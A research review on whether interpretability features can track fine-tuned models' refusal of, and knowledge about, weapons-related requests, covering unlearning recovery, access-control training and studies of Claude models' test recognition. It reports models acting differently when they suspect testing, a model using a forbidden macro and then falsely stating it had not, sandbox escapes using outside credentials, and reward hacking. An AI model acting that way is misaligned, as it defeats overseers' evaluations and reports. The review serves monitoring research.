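Suppose there are only two groups, refusal and hazard, and a refusal should produce the strengths (1, 0). If the model refuses with strengths of (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and D is 0.2. If it refuses with strengths of (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and D is 0.4, so the refusal counts as shallower.

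The main test used 75 prompts: 23 about harmless biology, 30 about subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, and 22 close to hazardous subjects. Each prompt had a direct, educational, role-play or obfuscated framing. DeLeeuw compared the answers of five small models but calculated D for only two, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 4 E2B.

| Model | Refusals on harmless biology | Refusals on hazard-adjacent prompts |
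|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 83% | 95% |
| Phi-3-mini | 87% | 95% |

Gemma 2 hedged on every hazard-adjacent prompt, partly because many prompts described a category instead of making a request. On 100 more explicit prompts, it refused 67 and answered 33. Gemma 4 refused 65 of the original 75 prompts in its normal chat format and none without it.

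Refusal may also follow legality or taboo more than danger. Gemma 2 refused some questions about growing an illegal but non-toxic psychedelic, but none of the 22 hazard-adjacent biology prompts. Each group had only three or four questions, and Llama showed no such pattern. Still, a test set for weapons advice should include subjects that are illegal but not especially dangerous, to check that a "danger" feature isn't detecting illegality.

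The internal results are harder to trust. In Gemma 2, the average D rose from 0.47 on harmless biology to 0.67 on hazard-adjacent prompts, but DeLeeuw had fitted T to the same 75 prompts. When he fitted it to prompts with different framing, the order reversed. Many of the selected features responded to general technical or governance vocabulary. The supposed refusal features were also active while the model complied on 82 of 100 harmless biology prompts.

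Gemma 4 gave the clearest result, with D averaging 0.896 for 59 answers that complied and 0.249 for 16 refusals, with no overlap. However, the label is one of the inputs to D, so the labels alone can create a gap. In the two-group example, the strengths (0.8, 0.6) give D = 0.2 if the answer is labeled a refusal, but D = 0.4 if it is labeled compliance and compliance should produce (0, 1). The labels may have created the gap in Gemma 4 too, because the scores within each group varied by only a few thousandths, which suggests that the measured features hardly changed between prompts. The SAE also failed to learn a lasting separation between hazardous and harmless text during training.

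The labels also have problems. A software fault initially mislabelled 29 of Gemma 2's 75 answers as refusals, but DeLeeuw corrected this. Gemma 4's 16 refusals are also hard to reconcile with its 65 in the format test, although the limit on answer length may explain some of the difference. DeLeeuw reports that neither Gemma model refused when answers were limited to 80 tokens. This is odd because models usually refuse in their opening words. In Epifantsev and colleagues' data, 99.5% of Llama's refusals began with the same word.

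Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a model normally represents a request as harmful while refusing it. An active hazard feature may help cause the refusal, so a refusal without one isn't necessarily safer. This is a problem for the idea of depth, because the audit treats active hazard features during a refusal as a warning sign. They were active in 39 of Gemma 2's 67 refusals of explicit prompts. The best test of depth would be to fine-tune the models and see whether the refusals with high D disappear first.

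### Evidence for each type of weapon

Biology has the most evidence, from *BioRefusalAudit* and the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. Epifantsev and colleagues analysed WMDP's 408 chemical questions separately. As in biology and cybersecurity, refusal built up gradually in the open-ended format and was absent in multiple choice. This is evidence that a general refusal signal responds to chemical questions, but they did not look for a feature specific to chemical weapons.

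None of these studies reports separate results for radiological or nuclear requests. WMDP has no questions on either, and Domingues and colleagues measured help with all CBRN weapons as one behaviour. If a model stopped refusing nuclear requests but still refused others, these tests might not show it.

Refusal signals seem more likely than harm signals to transfer between types of weapon. Zhao and colleagues found that in Qwen2, the refusal direction for hateful and violent requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other categories, compared with 0.6 for the harm directions. Reversing the harm direction for hateful and violent requests made the model classify all such requests as harmless, while reversing the harm direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of them.

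Their harm monitor also performed poorly on unfamiliar material. On a public moderation dataset, the version built on Qwen2 caught 20% to 51% of the harmful examples in each of eight categories. Adding a small number of examples from the relevant category, such as 50, raised this to 83% to 95%. A harm signal built from biological requests might miss nuclear ones, so a developer would need labelled prompts for each type of weapon.

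## Features that could show growth in dangerous knowledge

Refusal and harm features concern a model's willingness to help. To track its capability, a developer would want features that change as the model learns more about weapons. Researchers have found features that respond to the topic of biology or weapons, but nobody seems to have found one that shows how much a model knows about them. For now, test questions and short training runs are better evidence of dangerous knowledge than any feature.

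### Subjects, facts and skills

If a subject feature becomes more active after fine-tuning, the model may only be relating more of what it reads to that subject, without having learned more about it. SAEs and probes are good at detecting subjects, but a student can recognise a page of virology without being able to answer a question about it, and the bioweapons feature in Claude 3 Sonnet would presumably fire on the same text if the model knew far less.

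Stored facts are harder to detect. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. According to a Chinese press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), for 15 of the 18 facts tested, removing the fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that help the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges instead of García Márquez. The model had apparently lost the fact but kept the concept of a famous Latin American writer. A monitor that tracked only the concept would not have distinguished a model that knew the answer from one that didn't.

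Giving usable help also takes skill, such as planning a procedure or working out why it failed. No known feature represents this skill. Practical tasks measure it more directly, such as the test in which OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss had to find mistakes in laboratory procedures.

### What WMDP measures

The usual measure of dangerous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li, Pan and colleagues released in 2024 after removing operationally sensitive information. It has 3,668 questions, 1,987 of them about cybersecurity and the rest about biology and chemistry.

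With four options, a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/4

so k = (4a − 1)/3. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, report that Gemma-2B-it, a small chat model from Google, scored 44.0% on the biology questions. By this formula, it knew about 25% of the answers.

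In a stricter test, the researchers asked each WMDP biology question with the options in all 24 possible orders. The model was right every time on only 172 questions, or 13.5%. Of these, 39 didn't require knowledge of biology, because the model still chose the right answer in every order when it saw only the options and not the question. The longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, and options like "All of the above" are usually correct. Fine-tuning that made a model better at exams could therefore raise its WMDP score without teaching it anything about weapons. A developer should check whether scores on unrelated exams rose too.

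Multiple choice also tests recognition instead of recall. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B scored 79.2% on the WMDP biology questions when it was given the options and 42.7% when it had to write its own answers. At least one of three AI judges found details that someone could act on, such as quantities or conditions, in 45.0% of the written answers. A multiple-choice score can't measure this because each answer is only a letter.

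### Suppressing biology features in Gemma

If an SAE feature held dangerous knowledge, switching it off should remove that knowledge. Farrell and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B-it and its successor, Gemma-2-2B-it. Their main way of choosing features was to discard those that fired on more than about 1% of the tokens in a collection of Wikipedia text, then rank the rest by how often they fired on text related to biological weapons.

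In an invented example, a medical feature fires on 20% of the weapons-related tokens and 3% of the Wikipedia tokens, a virology feature on 8% and 0.2%, and a laboratory feature on 5% and 0.5%. The medical feature is excluded because it fires too often on Wikipedia, so virology ranks first and laboratory second. This procedure selects features that fire on text about a subject, but it doesn't test whether the model's answers depend on them.

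To suppress a feature, the researchers replaced its strength with a fixed negative value whenever it fired:

fᵢ → −c if fᵢ > 0, and otherwise fᵢ stays at 0

The example feature responded to text about evolution, mutation and adaptation, which any biology student would read. The test used one question that Gemma-2B-it originally answered correctly with a probability above 0.99. Setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference, but setting it to around −20 made the model just as confident in a wrong answer. Even at −30, the model did as well as before on unrelated exam questions.

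The most important result for monitoring is that the model could still answer when the feature was set to zero. The feature's ordinary activity therefore wasn't necessary for recalling the answer. A developer who saw this feature weaken after fine-tuning would have been wrong to conclude that the model had forgotten the fact.

At strongly negative values, the feature may work mainly as a detector that triggers a disruption. To test this, Farrell and colleagues kept the original features as detectors but pushed the activations in random directions instead of the features' own. This suppressed answers much less effectively in Gemma-2-2B-it, so the features' own directions mattered in that model, but it worked just as well in Gemma-2B-it. The suppression also depended on the order of the answer options. In the example above, it changed the answer in 19 of the 24 orders, and for other features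 and questions the number ranged from 2 to 24.

Suppressing 10 to 20 SAE features at once stopped Gemma-2-2B-it from correctly answering a significant share of the biology questions. Farrell and colleagues compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text while preserving them on ordinary text. The two methods could lower WMDP scores by similar amounts, but suppressing features reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, more than RMU did. It seemed to harm the model's predictions of ordinary web text less.

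This was an early experiment on small models, and Farrell and colleagues thought that wider dictionaries with more specific features might do better. They also acknowledged that their method leaves the knowledge in the weights, because it changes only the activations. RMU does change the weights, but it doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge either. Arditi and Chughtai, whom they cite, removed a single direction from the activations and recovered a significant fraction of what RMU had suppressed.

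### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity knowledge in WMDP. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports the main figures. On the standard test, where a model chooses the letter of an answer, the models' accuracy had fallen towards chance while their general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

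Suppose C is the right answer. An unlearned model might give the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24, so its answer on the standard test is A, which is wrong. But if its average log-probability per token is −1.2 for the text of C and between −1.9 and −2.3 for the text of the others, it still scores the text of C highest. The model therefore retains some of the knowledge even though it can no longer pick the right letter.

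This measure has limits too. Ranking four given answers is easier than producing one, and a model could still favour the right answer because of how it is written. Infobae points out that the study didn't test whether any of the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

Looking inside the models gives a better reason to think that the knowledge survived. Each model had about 460,000 neurons, according to 新智元. In several models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the right answers rank first again, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect.

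The methods that did best on the standard test behaved like a backdoor triggered by cybersecurity text. After unlearning, certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on that text but stayed weak on other text, and the resulting noise disrupted the answer. With four other methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR), the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. These methods also damaged the model's handling of ordinary text more.

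With two further methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. If u is a direction of length 1, removing it from an activation h gives

h′ = h − (h · u)u

For example, suppose the original activation is (3, 1), where the first entry determines the answer, and unlearning adds 20 to the second entry. The later layers receive (3, 21) and fail. Removing the direction (0, 1) gives (3, 0), which loses the original 1 but keeps the entry that determines the answer. 新智元 reports that removing the real shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Before the removal, these models apparently would not have been among the 14 that still favoured the right answer on most questions, so the count of 14 may be too low.

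In the backdoor-like models, neurons that respond to cybersecurity fired far more strongly, even though the models had become less able to answer questions about it. If later fine-tuning restored this ability by reducing the neurons' activity, a developer who treated strong activity as a sign of knowledge would wrongly conclude that the model had become safer.

### Telling recovered knowledge from new knowledge

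If a model already has dangerous knowledge, a small fine-tune may be enough to bring it back. In a 2024 experiment described by 新智元, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The models must have kept those facts, since the fine-tuning data didn't contain them.

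Recovered and new knowledge are equally useful to an attacker, but they call for different responses from the developer. If a customer's data taught the model new facts about pathogens, the developer can screen for similar data. If fine-tuning only restored knowledge the original model already had, that model is the problem, because many other datasets might restore the knowledge too, including ones that never mention pathogens.

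Measuring both the chosen letter and the most probable answer before and after fine-tuning would help tell them apart. The figures in this table are invented.

| What fine-tuning did | Chose the right letter | Found the right answer most probable |
|---|---|---|
| Restored access to old knowledge | 27% → 62% | 65% → 66% |
| Taught new knowledge | 27% → 62% | 28% → 63% |
| Improved only planning and troubleshooting | 62% → 62% | 65% → 65% |

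The standard score rises by the same amount in the top two rows, but only new knowledge changes which answer the model gives the highest probability. Neither measure detects the improvement in skill. The second row isn't conclusive, because the K-FADE and CUT models scored fairly low on both measures but still held much of the knowledge. A developer could check whether the original model already held the knowledge by fine-tuning it on half of the relevant facts and testing it on the other half, as Deeb and Roger did.

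Extra training can also improve a model's scores for reasons other than recovered knowledge. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post that tests whether unlearned biology knowledge returns after unrelated fine-tuning, controls for this by giving the base Llama model the same fine-tuning. If the base model gains 3 points and the unlearned model gains 20, about 17 of the 20 points probably reflect recovery.

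Once the developer has the result, features could help explain it. If fine-tuning recovered suppressed knowledge, hundreds of questions might share one change, such as a drop in whatever was suppressing the answers. New facts would more likely produce separate changes, each limited to the questions that fact concerns. Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning is a natural way to look for this difference, but the unlearning results don't show that it would work on an ordinary customer's fine-tune, where nobody has deliberately suppressed anything.

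### Keeping the knowledge but controlling access

Lee and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Their method, Token Inoculation, ties hazardous answers to a special token that only the company running the model can insert. They first continue the model's pre-training on biology text, with the token placed before the more hazardous sentences, about 40% of the total. They then fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the token just before the correct answer, and on 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no token. The token is absent in normal use, so the model refuses to answer hazardous questions.

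On Qwen2.5-14B, Token Inoculation cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the average score on ordinary exam questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. WMDP accuracy can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. Ordinary refusal training cut WMDP accuracy further, to 1.9%, but also cut the exam score to 47.9%. RMU came closer to Token Inoculation's results, with 22.9% on WMDP and 72.7% on the exam questions. Token Inoculation had the best balance between lowering WMDP accuracy and preserving the exam score on all five models tested, although it was less effective on Llama 3.1-8B, where WMDP accuracy was still 30.2% and the exam score fell from 71.9% to 56.2%.

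RMU looks worse when the models write their own answers. The RMU model almost never refused and gave wrong answers 91.2% of the time, but 13.8% of all its answers still contained details that someone could act on. On the 142 questions whose correct answers were actionable, the share was 38.7%, compared with 8.5% for Token Inoculation and 88.7% for the original model. A model that scores low after unlearning can therefore still give dangerous answers, as well as retain dangerous knowledge.

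Knowing more may even help a model to refuse the right questions. Lee and colleagues measure this as

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on benign questions) / (refusal rate on hazardous questions)

When the models wrote their own answers, those trained with Token Inoculation refused 87.9% of hazardous questions and 30.1% of ordinary virology questions, for a selectivity score of 0.66. Models given ordinary refusal training refused 94.7% and 48.2%, for a score of 0.49. The researchers then varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. The correlation is moderate, but it suggests that growth in knowledge isn't always a warning sign by itself.

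Token Inoculation would offer little protection to a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. The paper assumes an attacker who sees only the model's output and does not hold the weights. Typing the token into a question doesn't help users, because the model then refuses slightly more often. But the model still has the knowledge, and a short fine-tune might teach it to answer as if the token were there. The model could nonetheless be useful for research on monitoring, because its weights are the same with and without the token. If a feature changed greatly when the researchers inserted the token, it would be tracking whether the model can access the knowledge rather than whether it has it.

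Modular pretraining stores dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the network. In August 2025, Anthropic experimented with filtering harmful CBRN information out of pretraining data, but a filtered model lacks that knowledge even when the user is a vetted laboratory. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small group of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, for example, it can use its general weights to make predictions, but training mostly or entirely updates the virology neurons. Deleting those neurons after training removes most of what the model learned from the virology text. With four subjects, one training run can produce 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of subjects kept.

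The main experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the deleted subjects to try to restore the knowledge. The modular and filtered models resisted this well, but a model that had learned the subjects normally and then gone through an unlearning method called MaxEnt recovered to nearly the level of a model trained on everything.

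The speed of learning could help distinguish recovered knowledge from new knowledge. A model should relearn a subject quickly if its knowledge was only suppressed, but should need much more data if it never learned the subject. A developer could measure this speed by briefly training the original model on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject.

Roland and colleagues measure performance as a compute ratio, which is the fraction of a full training run that a baseline model needed to reach the same prediction loss. If the baseline trained for 100,000 steps and reached that loss after 30,000, the ratio is 0.3. The gap in this ratio between kept and deleted subjects grew as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. However, the ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size. Larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than smaller ones in absolute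 terms, so a large model may still know a lot about a subject after its module is deleted.

The results are preliminary. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could give useful help, and have not yet worked out how to turn a modular model into a chat model. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. This seems most likely for skills like planning and troubleshooting, since a model could learn them from almost any technical text.

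## What developers have learned from monitoring production models

Most of the evidence for tracking features comes from models fine-tuned on one narrow subject. Developers train production models for many purposes at once, so harmless changes could easily hide a dangerous one. Anthropic has still found meaningful changes by comparing features at different stages of a Claude model's training. The most important was an increase in features related to fake and fictional content during safety tests, which suggests that the model had become better at recognising the tests. However, these features only weakly predicted individual answers, and Anthropic bases its published judgements about weapons on capability tests.

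### Comparing two stages of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report on a model released in 2025, gives the most detailed comparison. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot, a copy of the model saved during post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). They checked that the SAE also worked well on other snapshots, then applied it to an early snapshot and the final model. For each set of prompts, they ranked features by how much their average activation had increased between the two, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o.

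Several sets contained honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. Features for suspicious, fictional or machine-generated text were among the ten that rose most. On one set, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, so the increase there couldn't have come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

The rankings were also noisy. On that same set, the top ten included features for word fragments, document formatting and JavaScript. On ordinary chat questions, the largest changes were mostly in features for conversation formatting, and on pre-training documents little changed. A developer who compared the snapshots only on general text could have missed the important change.

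Two of the features that became less active on honeypots respond to mystical, often harmful AI characters and to jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes the drop in activity as a sign that the model's alignment really improved.

The final model misbehaved less on the synthetic honeypots than the early snapshot, yet a feature for harmful "how to" requests had the fifth-largest increase on them. A feature for refusals and cautious language had the second-largest increase, so the model may have been getting better at both recognising harmful requests and refusing them. An alarm triggered by any rise in a harm feature would have gone off while the model was becoming safer.

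The researchers also used a method that needs no dictionary, called logit diff amplification. It exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for each possible next token:

amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)

Suppose "test" scores 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, while a rival word scores 2.5 in both. The new model ranks the rival higher, but amplifying the difference with α = 1 raises the score for "test" to 3, which puts it first. When the researchers amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the amplified model called scenarios tests more often, including some that Sonnet 4.5 had not. It was also blunter, probably because training had made Sonnet 4.5 less sycophantic. The method can reveal rare changes in behaviour, but it doesn't show how common they are in the unamplified model.

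### Suppressing test recognition

The researchers then steered Sonnet 4.5 away from 14 directions that might represent the model's recognition that it is being tested. Ten were SAE features, including four that had become more active during training. The other four came from subtracting activations on paired prompts, such as one describing a scenario as fictional and one describing it as real.

| Evaluation | Called the scenario a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed |
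|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | at most 8–9% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | at most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering away from ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so the effect depended on which features were steered. But most of the 14 directions produced misaligned actions at rates of 5% or less, and some had no effect. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Test recognition therefore seems to explain only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement.

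In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, suppressing some of these directions made the model more likely to follow harmful instructions, but it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. Even if so, this would be a problem for tests of weapons advice, because a model might refuse a dangerous request in a test and answer the same request from a real user.

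To see how much the features matter without steering, the researchers also took ten answers from the early snapshot for each of the 100 honeypots. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the four features that had risen distinguished aligned from misaligned answers only slightly better than chance. The features helped explain a change in average behaviour between snapshots, but they would be unreliable for detecting misalignment in a single conversation.

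OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found support for Anthropic's result in the written reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed signs that the models recognised a test from the reasoning, and decreased when they added them. Safety training also made the models mention tests more often. This method works only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested.

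### Translating activations into text

In 2026, Anthropic introduced a way to look for suspicions that the model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work as a pair. The first receives a single activation h and writes a short description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation as ĥ. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that reduce the error

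L = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the share of variation explained, 1 − L/V, where L is the average error and V is the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If V is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the share is 0.7. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so they left 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained.

This training does not reward descriptions for being true. The researchers first train both copies on summaries of text, which keeps the descriptions readable, but they still contain made-up claims. The Decoder reports that the descriptions got general themes right about 64% of the time and specific details only 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, and they recommend reading the descriptions for themes.

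Used this way, the method helped researchers find a fault in training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model began to answer in it, as if the model had inferred that the user was a foreigner. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. A developer who notices strange behaviour after fine-tuning could also use the method to decide which data to inspect.

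The researchers also tested Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if any of the descriptions referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were test-aware on ten of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, none of the responses stated that the model was being tested. Such statements appeared in more than 5% of responses only in a scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer.

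Those percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 4.9% of responses, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049. The researchers used 4% as an approximate noise level, but they based it on only two of 50 ordinary coding conversations. The true level could be well above 5%, so a result just over 5% is weak evidence by itself.

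The better evidence is that the measure changed as it should. Steering the model towards test recognition raised the measure on all six evaluations tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it the same on all 11 evaluations, although some of the differences were small. The measure can miss recognition, and in the blackmail scenario it gave a lower rate than the model's own words did, partly because it samples only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. It is therefore more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises one.

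Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also reused an auditing game in which the model secretly exploits flaws in its grader. This time the auditing agent had no access to the training data, and the interpretability tools had been trained only on general data. The Decoder reports that agents with the new method found the cause in 12% of runs, while agents limited to conversation or an SAE almost never did. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

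The result is useful to anyone who receives a fine-tuned model without its data, although a 12% success rate is low and the researchers had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The work required is a problem for screening, because the researchers built the autoencoder from the suspect model itself, so each fine-tune would need its own.

### Newer Claude models

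Anthropic used similar methods on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it offered only to selected partners in 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of part of that model's system card, reports that the descriptions referred to a safety evaluation in about 6.5% of audit turns where the model did not mention one. According to *Section 4a*, a companion summary, internal signals of concealment and rule-breaking were regularly active while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of it. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model used a macro after being told not to, then added a variable to its code stating that it hadn't. The descriptions in that case referred to misleading a grader.

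*White-Box Interpretability* also lists as a limitation that a feature's effects can change during post-training. A developer keeping a permanent watchlist would therefore have to repeat the steering tests as training goes on.

Anthropic's interpretability team has looked for quicker ways to choose features. The May 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates* reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. If this works on fine-tuned models, fewer features might need a steering test. The June issue describes SAEs that work with averages over a whole turn of conversation instead of single tokens. This might suit a trait like willingness to help, which lasts for a whole answer. The team presents both as early results.

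Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, this has had a modest effect on behaviour. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion of being tested more than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

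In one test from that report, Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment) and gave them tasks that mostly required escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Better test recognition could explain some of this improvement, but it probably isn't the main explanation, because Claude Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often overall and still scored 3.3%. Suppressing test recognition in both Mythos models, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would be a more direct check.

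*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of another Claude model's evaluation, argues that Anthropic underestimates the model's recognition of tests. It also objects that the evaluators are largely models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same objection applies to some of the interpretability work, because copies of Claude write the descriptions of Claude's activations and another Claude model has judged their accuracy. Steering experiments are less open to this objection when they measure a concrete action, such as whether the model deleted a file.

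### Probes for reward hacking

Researchers outside the large developers have also tested internal monitors on capable general-purpose models. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) studied three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks of multi-step tasks. The company found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. It then computed a difference-of-means direction from simple invented code examples and used probes to detect the same signal in real tasks.

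Goodfire says that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the written reasoning. A developer could use the probes during training to pause a run or to find broken tasks that reward cheating before the model learns from them. Goodfire sells interpretability software, so it has a commercial interest in these claims, and independent researchers should repeat the tests.

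The high rates partly depend on what counts as hacking. Goodfire's examples include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution, and only some of these are clearly cheating. The high rates also make the probes' task easier than most safety monitoring. Help with weapons is likely to be much rarer than cheating on benchmarks, so a larger share of the alarms from a probe for weapons help would be false.

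Goodfire also looked for internet text that strongly activates its direction, to check that the direction represents a real concept. One passage describes computers built to do well on speed tests, and another describes an AI system that cheated by hiding information. These examples suggest that the direction is related to gaming a measure. They also show that it responds to *discussion* of cheating, so it might activate when an honest model writes about flawed benchmarks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the same problem. Both coding conversations their measure flagged were about designing evaluations.

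### How developers judge weapons risk

Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 system card describes a feature comparison and a separate assessment of weapons risk. The feature comparison used eight sets of prompts on subjects such as blackmail, financial crime and flattery, but none was specifically about CBRN weapons. Anthropic assessed weapons risk by testing the model's knowledge, practical skill and performance on long tasks. It concentrated on biology and relied on partners for chemical, radiological and nuclear assessments.

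Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts that model in the same category because it had several of the same weaknesses.

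Internal measurements could still help developers check whether their tests are realistic. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations sometimes named the benchmark that a question came from. If a model recognises a set of weapons questions as a test, its refusals may be weak evidence of how it treats real users. The developer could make the questions more realistic and see whether test recognition and refusals both fall.

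In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda says Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 study influenced his team's decision to focus on practical safety problems.

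## How to test whether feature tracking predicts risk

A proper test would choose the features in advance, then check whether they predict how willing and able new fine-tuned models are to help with weapons. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest experiment predicted emergent misalignment, mainly from simple directions instead of learned features. Its predictor made few errors on new datasets, but on one new model it missed every dangerous case until the researchers refitted it.

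### What researchers have already tested

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each original model, they found seven difference-of-means directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. During training they regularly saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, ran 115 neutral prompts through it and averaged the activations. For each direction d, they recorded the movement

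Δs = (h̄′ − h̄) · d

where h̄ is the average activation before fine-tuning and h̄′ the average at the checkpoint. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimated the rate of misaligned answers from the seven movements.

The researchers fitted a monitor for each model, using 48 training runs on four datasets, and tested the monitors on 36 runs on three other datasets. The test runs produced 468 checkpoints. The researchers counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 checkpoints exceeded that threshold.

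| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Seven random directions missed 43.9%, so the choice of traits clearly matters. The SAE result is weaker evidence because Nghiem and colleagues subtracted the activations first and ran their SAE on the difference, whereas OpenAI ran its SAE on each model and then subtracted the feature strengths. An SAE learns to encode activations, and a small difference between them may not reach its thresholds. For example, if a feature's strength is ReLU(x − 1) and x rises from 5 to 5.5, the strength rises by 0.5. But if the SAE receives only the difference of 0.5, the strength is zero.

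The safe models in the test also varied little. Only 12 of the 36 runs stayed below 6% throughout, and all 12 used the same dataset of number sequences. The monitor flagged none of them, but with only 12 runs, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 22%. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they may have been early warnings.

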